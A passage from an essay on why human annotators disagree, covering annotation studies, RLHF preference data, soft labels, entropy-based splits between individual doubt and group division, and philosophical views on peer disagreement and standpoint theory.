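| Person who gave the label | 0.02 |

These results fit neither account, because the item matters too much for personal truths and the person judging matters too much for a shared truth. Chew and colleagues nevertheless give weight to the differences between judges and to the pairings, and conclude that personal truths describe VariErr better. But the differences between judges show mainly that some people approve labels more readily than others, which they can do without holding a distinctive view of any particular item.

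The pairings would be the most direct evidence of shared outlooks, but they account for only about a tenth of the total variance. The estimate is based on four people, who form 16 pairings. In four of these, annotators judged their own labels, so some of the effect may come from people favouring their own work. Chew and colleagues also note that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, and that experts may form one group and novices another. They describe the diagnostic as evidence towards human label variation, "not a proof of" it.

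A more cautious conclusion is that VariErr contains some items that are hard for everyone and some lasting differences between annotators. It provides little evidence that those differences are separate, equally valid truths. The usual chance of approval was about 90%, so the annotators agreed much more than they disagreed. Chew and colleagues recommend future studies with more annotators, real repeated judgments and more subjective tasks. Such a study of fairness judgments would test the claim about values much better.

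### Sorting disagreements by cause

Another approach is to read the disputed items and work out what people disagreed about. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) identifies ten causes and groups them under uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and the behaviour of annotators. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) estimate how common such causes are in a task where annotators decide how two sentences relate, for instance as cause and effect. They examined 300 labels from three annotators:

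- 35% matched at least one other annotator's label.
- 31% differed because the passage supported more than one reading.
- 15% differed because the passage was demanding, with complex sentences or cues that some annotators overlooked.
- 11% were errors that the researchers could not justify.
- 8% differed because of the task design, which required annotators to choose a connecting word even when the right one sounded unnatural.

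Errors therefore made up about one in six of the labels that disagreed. Yung and colleagues also found that some annotators chose "no relation" when a passage was too hard. A model trained to predict individual annotators' labels learned one person's preference for comparisons and another's for causes, but it often failed to predict the "no relation" answers they gave to hard passages. An apparent personal preference in the data may instead be a way of coping with difficult items.

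Missing answers can look like disagreement too. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines emotion labels for 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One of the three annotators labelled only 184 of them. This annotator's agreement with a colleague, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 across the whole book but 0.39 on those 184 passages. The other two annotators also agreed with each other more on the 184, so the higher score may be partly because those passages were easier to label.

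Öhman and colleagues show that soft labels do not preserve these distinctions. Suppose two of three annotators choose only "fear" for a passage and the third chooses only "anticipation". For another passage, one annotator chooses both emotions, another chooses only "fear", and the third leaves a blank. If the blank counts as choosing neither, "fear" gets two votes out of three and "anticipation" gets one for both passages. A reader who sees only the vote shares cannot tell whether anyone combined the emotions, saw them as alternatives or gave no answer.

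### What people disagree about in preference data

The annotation studies above deal mostly with language. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two datasets that developers use to train chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judge each pair, saying which answer is better and whether the difference is slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues obtained the full set.

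A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this rule, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new examples from each dataset. Their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58, so they often disagreed about the causes. An example can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

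| Cause of diverging preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
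| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. An unclear prompt in HelpSteer2 asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other began to act as one.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, but the table does not fully establish this. Its last category covers mistakes in the AI answers, such as invented facts, which some annotators may have missed or considered unimportant. No category covers annotators who clicked carelessly or misunderstood the task. The researchers inferred plausible reasons from the examples, whereas VariErr asked the annotators for their reasons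 and had them check their answers.

Even if every preference was sincere, much of this disagreement reveals little about moral or political values. In HelpSteer2, disputes about whether to comply with a request appeared in only 4% of the diverging examples, while disputes about length appeared in 44%. A method that preserves disagreement in this dataset will mostly preserve differences over style and unclear requests. MultiPref contains more disputes about refusals. One prompt, for example, was a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and the two answers were an objection to the practice and a list of methods.

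The causes also need different remedies. A chatbot can ask a user to clarify an unclear prompt, and users can choose between long and short answers. Neither remedy settles whether the chatbot should help someone physically discipline a pet. A developer who knows only that preferences diverged cannot tell which problem to solve. These proportions depend on the prompts, which came mainly from ordinary users. A dataset of moral dilemmas would probably contain fewer disputes about format.

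### How instructions create or remove disagreement

The amount of disagreement also depends on what researchers ask. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a view from the guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

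| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same criteria question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78 on the same posts. The third group, given only a short definition, disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal views, and mostly on the same posts, so the wording of the question was not enough to produce this increase. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators fall back on their own opinions when the instructions leave room for them.

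High agreement in the second group shows that people can apply the same rule, but they may still disagree with it. Suppose the guidelines for the restaurant text say to mark any policy "unfair" if it costs staff money because they have children. All five annotators might then choose "unfair", even if two of them think the manager did nothing wrong. The data would not include their disagreement because nobody asked about it.

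Röttger and colleagues think the choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation should depend on how the data will be used. A social media company needs moderators to apply its content policy consistently, so it should use prescriptive annotation and treat disagreement as a sign that somebody misapplied the rules or that the rules are unclear. A researcher who wants to know how opinions differ should use descriptive annotation, where low agreement might reflect different beliefs or errors. The least useful datasets fall between the two approaches and neither apply one policy consistently nor record a clear range of opinions.

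Prescriptive guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it. They also let whoever writes them decide which view counts, and no guidelines cover every case. Very strict rules can produce agreement on labels that few people would accept. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers worked hard to achieve high agreement. Under their rules, *America's Funniest Home Videos* fell in the same category of violence as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

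A team that finds disagreement therefore needs to examine its instructions before drawing conclusions about its annotators. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study to test whether clearer instructions settle the disputes or the answers depend on personal judgment. This works best when the new instructions explain what the question means. If they also state which answer to give, agreement will rise even among people whose opinions have not changed.

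### Asking the same person twice

Asking people the same question more than once can help separate lasting differences between them from passing fluctuations, because someone who changes their answer is unlikely to be expressing a firm view each time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators rated ambiguous images and rated some of them again five months later. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Annotators were more consistent with themselves than with each other, as we would expect if some of their differences are lasting.

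Suppose each rating combines a shared reading of the image, a lasting personal deviation and a passing fluctuation. The two correlations then give a rough estimate of how much each contributes to the variation in ratings. Different people's ratings have only the shared reading in common, so it accounts for about 67%. One person's two ratings also share the personal deviation, which accounts for the difference between the two correlations, about 12%. The passing fluctuation accounts for the remaining 1 − 0.788, or about 21%. On these figures, much of what looks like disagreement between people also occurs within one person over time. The proportions could be quite different for moral questions.

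Preferences between AI answers can be unstable over much shorter periods. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Judgments that one answer was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where participants had called one answer "much better". Zhang and colleagues' figures of 39% and 24% include pairs in which one side of the disagreement had only a slight preference, so their figures of 11% and 15%, where both sides had significant preferences, are probably a safer estimate of lasting disagreement.

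Moral judgments need the same check. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which participants chose which of two or more patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. Systems that learn from people's moral choices usually assume that the answers would be the same on another day. If the answers change, an AI tool trained on them may fail to represent participants' values, according to the paper.

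Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should tell mistakes from real differences in judgment before they choose how to aggregate responses. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot on people's preferences. Behavioural scientists have known for decades that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two preference datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

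A filter with such large effects needs its own justification. Some of the people it removes may be careless, but others may feel torn about difficult cases, and removing those people leaves a group that is more decided than the population. The filter can also keep people with poor judgment if they are consistent. For example, an annotator who always misses sarcasm would pass every repeat test.

Repeat tests are also hard to time, because people may remember their answers after a short gap and may have changed their minds for good reasons after a long one. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a test that avoids exact repetition. If an annotator prefers answer A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C, and researchers can count how often this fails. But a careful annotator might also fail this test, for example by preferring A to B for its accuracy,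 B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its tone.

### When working conditions shift everyone's answers

Passing fluctuations in annotators' judgments cancel out in a large dataset if they affect people in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that some may not cancel out. Annotators who spend weeks reading about self-harm, abuse or violence may become distressed, and the paper predicts that distressed annotators will favour answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional approval.

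Suppose annotators make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The share of judgments favoring that answer then rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Adding more annotators who work under the same conditions does not reduce this shift.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200 and whose judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Dividing 1,000 by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 gives the equivalent of about 48 independent annotators. The correlation does not itself change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure precisely.

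They propose an audit to look for this effect. Companies rarely record how annotators feel, but they may have timestamps, session lengths and a history of the prompts each person saw. With these, an auditor could check whether preferences change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many annotators change at the same time. The auditor would also have to account for changes in the topics, guidelines and AI models that produced the answers. If preferences stay stable after these adjustments, the hypothesis becomes less likely. Only the companies have the records needed to test one of its five predictions, that the preference for unconditional approval grows with exposure to distressing material.

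So far this is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that the effect has shaped any particular model. If the effect exists, an ordinary repeat test could miss it, because annotators who answer again under the same strain may give the same answers. To detect it, researchers would need to ask the same people again under better working conditions.

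## Uncertain people and divided groups

A repeat test can show that an annotator's answer is stable, but some people give the same answer every time and are still unsure of it. Suppose ten annotators each state the probability that the restaurant manager's shift policy is unfair. The average is 0.5 if all ten say 0.5, and also if five say 1 and five say 0. In the first case everyone is unsure, and in the second everyone is certain but they disagree, so a team that keeps only the average cannot tell the two cases apart.

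### Separating doubt from division

Entropy, a measure from information theory, makes it possible to separate the two. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. The entropy of a group's average is the sum of two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the individuals + average divergence of the individuals from the group's average

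The first part measures how uncertain individuals are, and the second measures how much they disagree with each other. If a person gives a probability of p and the group's average is m, that person's divergence is p log₂(p/m) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − m)), which is 0 when p equals m.

| Ten annotators | Average | Doubt (bits) | Division (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
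| Five say 1, five say 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five say 0.9, five say 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |

In the last row, each person's entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47, and each person's divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53.

These groups call for different responses. If everyone says 0.5, the annotators may lack information, so the team could add context, such as whether the parents had turned down the best-paid shifts, and ask again. If five are certain of each answer, context is less likely to help. Ten people are too few to distinguish an even split from a 60–40 one, so the team could ask more people to learn how the wider population divides. The system may then have to report both answers. With the mixed group, the team could add context first and see how much division remains.

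Context does not reliably reduce disagreement, however. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five people judge 225 inference items in two versions, one with a caption as the premise and the other with the photograph it described. With the photograph, disagreement fell on 63 items but rose on 85. A photograph can settle what a caption leaves open, but it also contains more details for people to interpret differently.

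### What one label per person leaves out

The decomposition needs a probability from each person, but annotators usually give only a single choice. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes a case in which every annotator is 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. They all choose the first, so the data look unanimous.

Forced choices can also make an uncertain group look divided to anyone who treats the answers as firm opinions. If ten annotators who are all at 0.5 must answer yes or no, they can only guess, and their guesses will split 6–4 or closer about two-thirds of the time.

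In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) built a model that predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Comments go to human moderators when the predicted disagreement exceeds a level the moderators choose. If the training data contain only one choice per person, the moderators cannot tell from the prediction whether people found a comment unclear or had firm and opposite views of it.

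A model may also predict a value near 0.5 because it lacks evidence. An AI judge, a model that evaluates answers in place of people, might predict an even split because it has good evidence that people divide evenly, or because it has little evidence of how they would answer. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these two sources of uncertainty with a formula of the same form as the one above. More human labels reduce the uncertainty that comes from a lack of evidence, but not the disagreement between people.

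Lail used ChaosNLI to test whether the decomposition helps a team decide which items to send to human annotators, with a budget that covered a tenth of the items. Choosing the items with the highest epistemic uncertainty reduced prediction error by 15.0 units, while choosing those with the highest total entropy reduced it by 8.2. But choosing the items with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, so most of the gain did not require the decomposition.

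### Asking people how sure they are

The simplest way to record doubt is a confidence rating. Annotators for *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset about how social media posts respond to rumours, rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Anyone who gave a rating of 3 or lower could also name a second choice.

Researchers can also collect soft labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this: counting many people's single choices, or asking each person for probabilities. CIFAR-10H, the dataset behind *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), is an early example of the first. About 51 people sorted each of its 10,000 small photographs into one of ten categories.

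Collins and colleagues used the second method on 1,000 of the same photographs. They asked 248 people for the most probable category and its probability, a second category if they had one in mind, and any categories that were definitely wrong. If someone gave "truck" 70% and "automobile" 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories the person had not ruled out. Models trained on these labels, from about six people per photograph, did almost as well as models trained on CIFAR-10H, which used 51. Their prediction error was 1.37, compared with 1.33 for CIFAR-10H and 2.03 for ordinary single labels. Each answer took longer, so the cost fell by less than the number of people did.

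Annotators comparing two AI answers can express doubt only if the form allows it. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), datasets of human preferences rarely let people say that neither answer is better. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) does, with one option for a tie and another for answers that are both bad or impossible to judge. Separating ties from answers that are impossible to judge matters because an annotator can be sure that two answers are equally good.

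Many forms also ask how strong a preference is. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again 73.9% of the time after a strong preference and 58.6% after a slight one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that when a group of annotators agrees on the better answer, another annotator is more likely to agree too if the group's preferences are strong.

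Strength of preference differs from confidence, since an annotator can be certain that one answer is slightly better. Stated strength may also add little once a team knows how many people agree. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the MultiPref dataset, which has four annotators per pair. Adding each annotator's stated strength of preference improved the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Adding the level of agreement among the four improved it by 3.0 points.

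### What soft labels add to training

The benefit of soft labels is easy to overestimate. When several people relabel an image, the most popular label may change, so a model trained on their answers may improve only because they corrected a mistake. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) designed an experiment to separate the effect of these corrections from the effect of soft labels (*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*).

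Researchers showed 480 people images of digits, some handwritten and some that a program had generated to be ambiguous. For each image, people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers averaged the answers of about six people into a soft label, counting "unsure" as half a "yes". They trained three small neural networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels.

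On the generated images that people disagreed about, the new majority labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the network. The soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points and brought the networks' probabilities closer to people's answers. For the most accurate network, the divergence between the two fell from 0.91 with majority labels to 0.48 with soft labels.

Part of that closer match is to be expected, because the researchers used soft labels both to train the networks and to score them. Counting "unsure" as a full "yes" also worked about as well as counting it as half, so most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which digits people considered possible rather than how sure they were.

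Politeness is closer to values than digits are. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) included a dataset in which about seven people rated the politeness of each text. Soft labels made from pooled votes left accuracy at 52% but reduced the divergence from people's answers by 16%. The paper reports an average reduction of 32% across three datasets, but the results for each dataset work out at 13% for ChaosNLI, 16% for politeness and 32% for photographs. The gain on text was therefore about half the gain on images.

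Results for emotion labels are less favourable. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) tested whether a model was more uncertain about the emotions that people disagreed about more. The correlation between uncertainty and disagreement was 0.49 after training on soft labels and 0.56 after training on majority labels, but the margins of error overlap widely.

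### Confident people who disagree

Riedler and colleagues also asked their annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. With captions as premises, average confidence was 5.39 on items where all five people agreed and 4.67 on items that split them three to two. People were a little less sure when the group was divided, but still fairly confident. A rating of 4.67 is not a probability, so it cannot go directly into the decomposition, but it suggests that many of these splits resemble the last row of the table, where individuals are uncertain and the group is divided.

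In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One poster had not told their partner about being a millionaire. The researchers used an AI model to classify how certain each commenter sounded. When fewer than about 30% of commenters took the minority side, the majority was usually more certain. When the split was nearly even, either side could be more certain.

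The vote alone therefore did not show how sure people were, at least on the closest dilemmas. The forum may also underrepresent doubt, because undecided readers probably commented less often.

### Other people's disagreement as evidence

The discussion so far has treated each annotator's confidence as fixed, but philosophers ask whether people should change their confidence when they learn that others disagree. Suppose two spectators with equally good eyesight and equally good views watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. At least one of them must be mistaken, so the disagreement gives each of them higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable their own judgment is, rather than a new fact about the race.

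On the conciliatory view, both spectators should become less confident. David Christensen is a prominent defender of this view, and Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strong version called the equal weight view. On that version, a person should give the conclusion of an epistemic peer, someone they consider equally likely to be right, the same weight as their own. Elga argues that denying this leads to an absurd result, because people could then come to believe they were better judges than their peers just by counting their disagreements and assuming that the peers had made most of the mistakes.

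On the steadfast view, it is sometimes rational to keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal weight view leaves out what the original evidence supports. Under that view, both people must meet in the middle even if only one has assessed the evidence correctly, so a badly reasoned belief affects the outcome as much as a well-reasoned one. Kelly argues that a rational response takes account of both the original evidence and the peer's disagreement. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of the steadfast and equal weight views converge.

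Suppose half the annotators of an item say 0.9 and half say 0.1. If they are all peers, the equal weight view implies that a model's confidence should be about 0.5. If some are better judges than others, Elga's view gives the better judges more weight, much as Dawid–Skene does. On Kelly's view, a model could be right to be highly confident despite an even split if the reasons clearly favour one side. The labels do not include those reasons, so a developer who wanted to follow Kelly would need additional data, such as the written explanations in VariErr.

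Conciliation would also change the data. If these annotators saw each other's answers and all moved to 0.5, the average would stay the same and the total entropy would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be doubt, instead of 0.47 bits of doubt and 0.53 bits of division. The team would lose the record of two opposing views.

People only sometimes change their verdict or lose confidence when they learn that others disagree. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 participants for a verdict on a Reddit dilemma and a confidence rating, showed some of them how the forum had voted, and asked again. Those who saw the vote changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see it. The figure was 27.3% for participants who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% for those in the majority. Others became more confident. A team that wants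 to measure division should therefore collect judgments before annotators see each other's answers.

Another difficulty for the equal weight view is that it seems to require people to suspend judgment on every moral issue that divides their well-informed friends. Elga replies that people who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related questions too, and so have no reason to regard each other as peers. This reply lets people keep their moral convictions but makes the view harder to apply to value data, because annotators who disagree about fairness may also disagree about who is a good judge of it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), Elga also accepts that fully conciliatory views, such as the equal weight view, can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about how to respond to disagreement, and recommends making an exception for that question.

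In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply this debate to AI development and count higher-order evidence among the benefits of disagreement. They argue that disagreement is useful even for complex tasks with objective answers, where it can indicate that a team is overconfident. They also say that only relevant disagreement has this value, so a developer still has to decide which disagreement is relevant.

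### Doubt about facts and doubt about principles

A photograph of the finish could show which of the two spectators was wrong, but moral disagreements rarely have a check like that. Suppose two annotators know everything about the restaurant, but one thinks that pay should depend only on work and the other thinks that employers should make allowances for parents. If there is a correct moral answer, their disagreement gives each of them a reason to doubt their own judgment. Otherwise, it shows only that their values differ, and neither has a reason to be less confident. Chen and colleagues leave open whether people should change their moral judgments in response to a vote, and their experiment does not show that the revised judgments were better.

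One person can also have either kind of doubt. An annotator might say 0.5 because they do not know whether the parents turned down the best-paid shifts. Another might know all the facts and still be unable to choose between the two principles, a state philosophers call moral uncertainty. More context can help the first annotator but may not help the second. Both give the same confidence rating, so a team would have to ask what each annotator is unsure about.

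Philosophers disagree about how someone should act under moral uncertainty. One proposal is to follow the principle that seems most likely to be right. Another is to weigh each principle by both its probability and how much is at stake if it is right. Suppose an annotator gives a 60% probability to a principle on which changing the shift policy would be a minor wrong, with a weight of 1, and 40% to a principle on which keeping it would be a serious wrong, with a weight of 10. The first proposal favors keeping the policy, while the second favors changing it because the expected wrong is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from changing it and 0.4 × 10 = 4 from keeping it. The second proposal requires a common scale for wrongs under different moral principles, and philosophers dispute whether one exists. A label of "fair, 60% sure" would not contain enough information to apply the second proposal.

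### How far to trust reported confidence

*Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between annotators as real uncertainty about an item, but treats an annotator's low confidence as a sign of noisy measurement, since it may come from unclear guidelines or a difficult task. This is reasonable when better guidelines would remove the doubt, but less so when an annotator understands the task and is torn between two principles.

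Even sincere reports can be inaccurate. Pavlovic and colleagues cite research showing that people are poor at expressing their confidence in numbers, so they offered "unsure" instead. Suppose five annotators say 0.9 and five say 0.1, but well-calibrated answers would have been 0.7 and 0.3. The calibrated answers give 0.88 bits of doubt and 0.12 bits of division, while the reported ones give 0.47 and 0.53. Overconfidence makes the division look more than four times as large as it is.

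On factual questions, researchers can detect overconfidence by checking how often people who say they are 90% sure are right. Questions about fairness have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can check only whether confident annotators are consistent or whether others agree with them, and neither test shows that the confidence was justified.

People also use the same scale differently, which matters most when a team gives confident people more weight. One method tested for *SCRum-9* weights each vote by the annotator's confidence. Suppose three junior employees call the shift policy unfair with a weight of 0.6 each, and two managers call it fair with a weight of 1 each. "Fair" wins by 2 to 1.8, although most people chose "unfair". If the employees hedged because of their rank, or because they grew up in a culture where it is rude to sound certain, the weighting gives them less influence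 because of how they express themselves.

Another method in *SCRum-9* adjusts each person's ratings according to how often they agree with the others. This can correct for someone who always chooses 5 but, like Dawid–Skene, it may discount a well-informed minority.

A rating in the middle of a scale may reflect a moderate judgment rather than doubt. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), annotators scored answers to questions about COVID-19 from 0 to 1, and 0.5 meant that an answer was partly correct. Similarly, someone who rates the shift policy 50 out of 100 for unfairness may be sure that it is moderately unfair. A team can distinguish the two by asking annotators how unfair the policy is and, in a separate question, how sure they are of that rating.

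## Why social position can bear on what a person knows

Elga's equal weight view and the Dawid–Skene algorithm both give better judges more influence, so they depend on identifying those judges. Since the 1970s, feminist philosophers have argued that a person's social position can make them a better judge of some subjects.

Suppose five annotators read a job reference that calls an employee "a strong Black woman who never needs help". Four label it praise. The fifth, a Black woman, labels it demeaning because she recognises a stereotype that people use to excuse leaving Black women without support. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite the "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype that can seem positive. The fifth label may reflect only different tastes and count as one opinion out of five, but if she has noticed something that the others missed, the majority label is wrong. Standpoint theory tries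 to explain how the others could have missed it.

### The view from nowhere

Standpoint theorists reject the ideal that knowledge should not depend on who the knower is. This ideal is usually called "the view from nowhere", after the title of Nagel's 1986 book about the human ability to consider the world from "nowhere in particular". Nagel's *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) had already described objectivity as a method in which a person steps back from their view of something and forms a new view that includes the old one and its relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one can confirm or correct.

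Nagel's main example is physics. People first realised that they perceive things because those things act on their bodies. They then saw that the properties that cause these perceptions also affect other objects, and exist when nobody perceives them, so a thing's true nature may not resemble how it looks. Finally, they tried to describe that nature without mentioning how the thing looks, smells or feels to anyone. A rational creature with quite different senses could understand that description.

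Nagel also argues that the method has limits, because "not everything is better understood the more objectively it is viewed". Points of view are part of the world, but physics leaves them out. To understand other minds, people have to think of their own perspective as one among many, while still treating each of them as a perspective. Critics of the "view from nowhere" are therefore often attacking a simpler position than Nagel's.

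Arzberger and colleagues use the phrase to criticise annotation projects that treat annotators as interchangeable. A majority vote does not meet Nagel's standard either, because it only selects the more common reaction. Someone following Nagel's method would try to explain why four annotators see the reference as praise and one sees it as demeaning.

### Situated knowledge

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". She argues that every way of seeing has a location and leaves something out. A dog sees few colours but has a large part of its brain devoted to smell, and people produce the colours in a space probe's photographs from the signals it sends. People who present their view as coming from nowhere avoid answering for what they chose to look at and how. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision",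 because others can question a view only if they know where it comes from.

Haraway rejects relativism, the position that every perspective is as good as any other. She sees it as another god trick, "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Her essay therefore gives little support to the theory, sometimes paired with strong perspectivism, that several answers to the same item are all valid. It doesn't support pooling the labels either, since she also opposes building a whole view by "summing and subsuming parts".

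Haraway prefers the views of people with little power because she thinks such people are least likely to forget that all knowledge involves interpretation. But these views need critical examination like any others, and outsiders may romanticise them or claim to speak for them. Being a woman or a labourer is also not enough to give someone such a view. Haraway writes that situated knowledges "are about communities, not about isolated individuals".

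### Strong objectivity

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, starts from a weakness in ordinary scientific method. When research teams with different values repeat an experiment, a result that depends on one team's values stands out, but a value that all the teams share affects every result in the same way, so nobody notices it. Averaging annotations has a similar problem, because it cannot remove an error that all the annotators share. In both cases, repeating the work with similar people only makes the shared assumption look better supported.

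Harding's remedy is to start research from the lives of marginalised people. One example comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do much of the work of caring for children, the sick, the old and men, which frees men in ruling groups to concentrate on abstract work. The better the women do this work, the less those men notice that it is work. A researcher who starts from the men's lives may never ask who does the caring, while one who starts from the women's lives will ask why it falls to them and how this affects the economy and the family.

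Harding claims only that marginalised lives are a good source of questions, because the answers may be found elsewhere, for instance in policymakers' decisions. She says that starting from these lives does not guarantee an objective result.

Harding's "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine themselves and their communities, including the social causes of their own beliefs, as critically as they examine their subject. An annotation team would have to study its own choices as well as its annotators' labels. For example, if its form makes annotators choose between "praise" and "insult", the team has assumed that a text cannot be both, and even perfect agreement among the annotators would not reveal that assumption.

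Harding also denies that objectivity means removing all values from research. She claims that values which advance democracy have tended to produce less distorted beliefs, a historical generalisation that a reader could doubt while accepting the argument about shared assumptions.

### The three theses of standpoint theory

Standpoint theory goes back to Hegel's idea that the relationship between a master and a slave looks different from the slave's side. Marx, Engels and Lukács applied this idea to industrial workers, and in the 1970s several feminist thinkers applied it to women. Toole's *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (2023) states the theory as three theses, as do Fazelpour and Fleisher. Each thesis explains part of what happens with the job reference.

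According to the **situated knowledge thesis**, what a person can know depends on their history and social situation. The fifth annotator may have heard people call her strong just before they gave her extra work or turned down her request for help. The other four may have heard the phrase only as a compliment. She and the other four therefore judge the same sentence using different evidence.

According to the **achievement thesis**, a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people develop together by reflecting on oppression and resisting it. The fifth annotator, relying on her experience alone, might feel uneasy about the phrase without knowing why, or might like it. By comparing experiences with other Black women, she can recognise a pattern and learn concepts for it, such as "misogynoir" (misogyny directed at Black women). Theorists call this consciousness-raising, and Toole compares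 it to the training that makes someone an expert.

The **epistemic advantage thesis** holds that such a standpoint can give people better access to knowledge about some subjects. The fifth annotator is more likely than the others to notice that the reference relies on a stereotype, but her standpoint would not help her judge an answer about chemistry.

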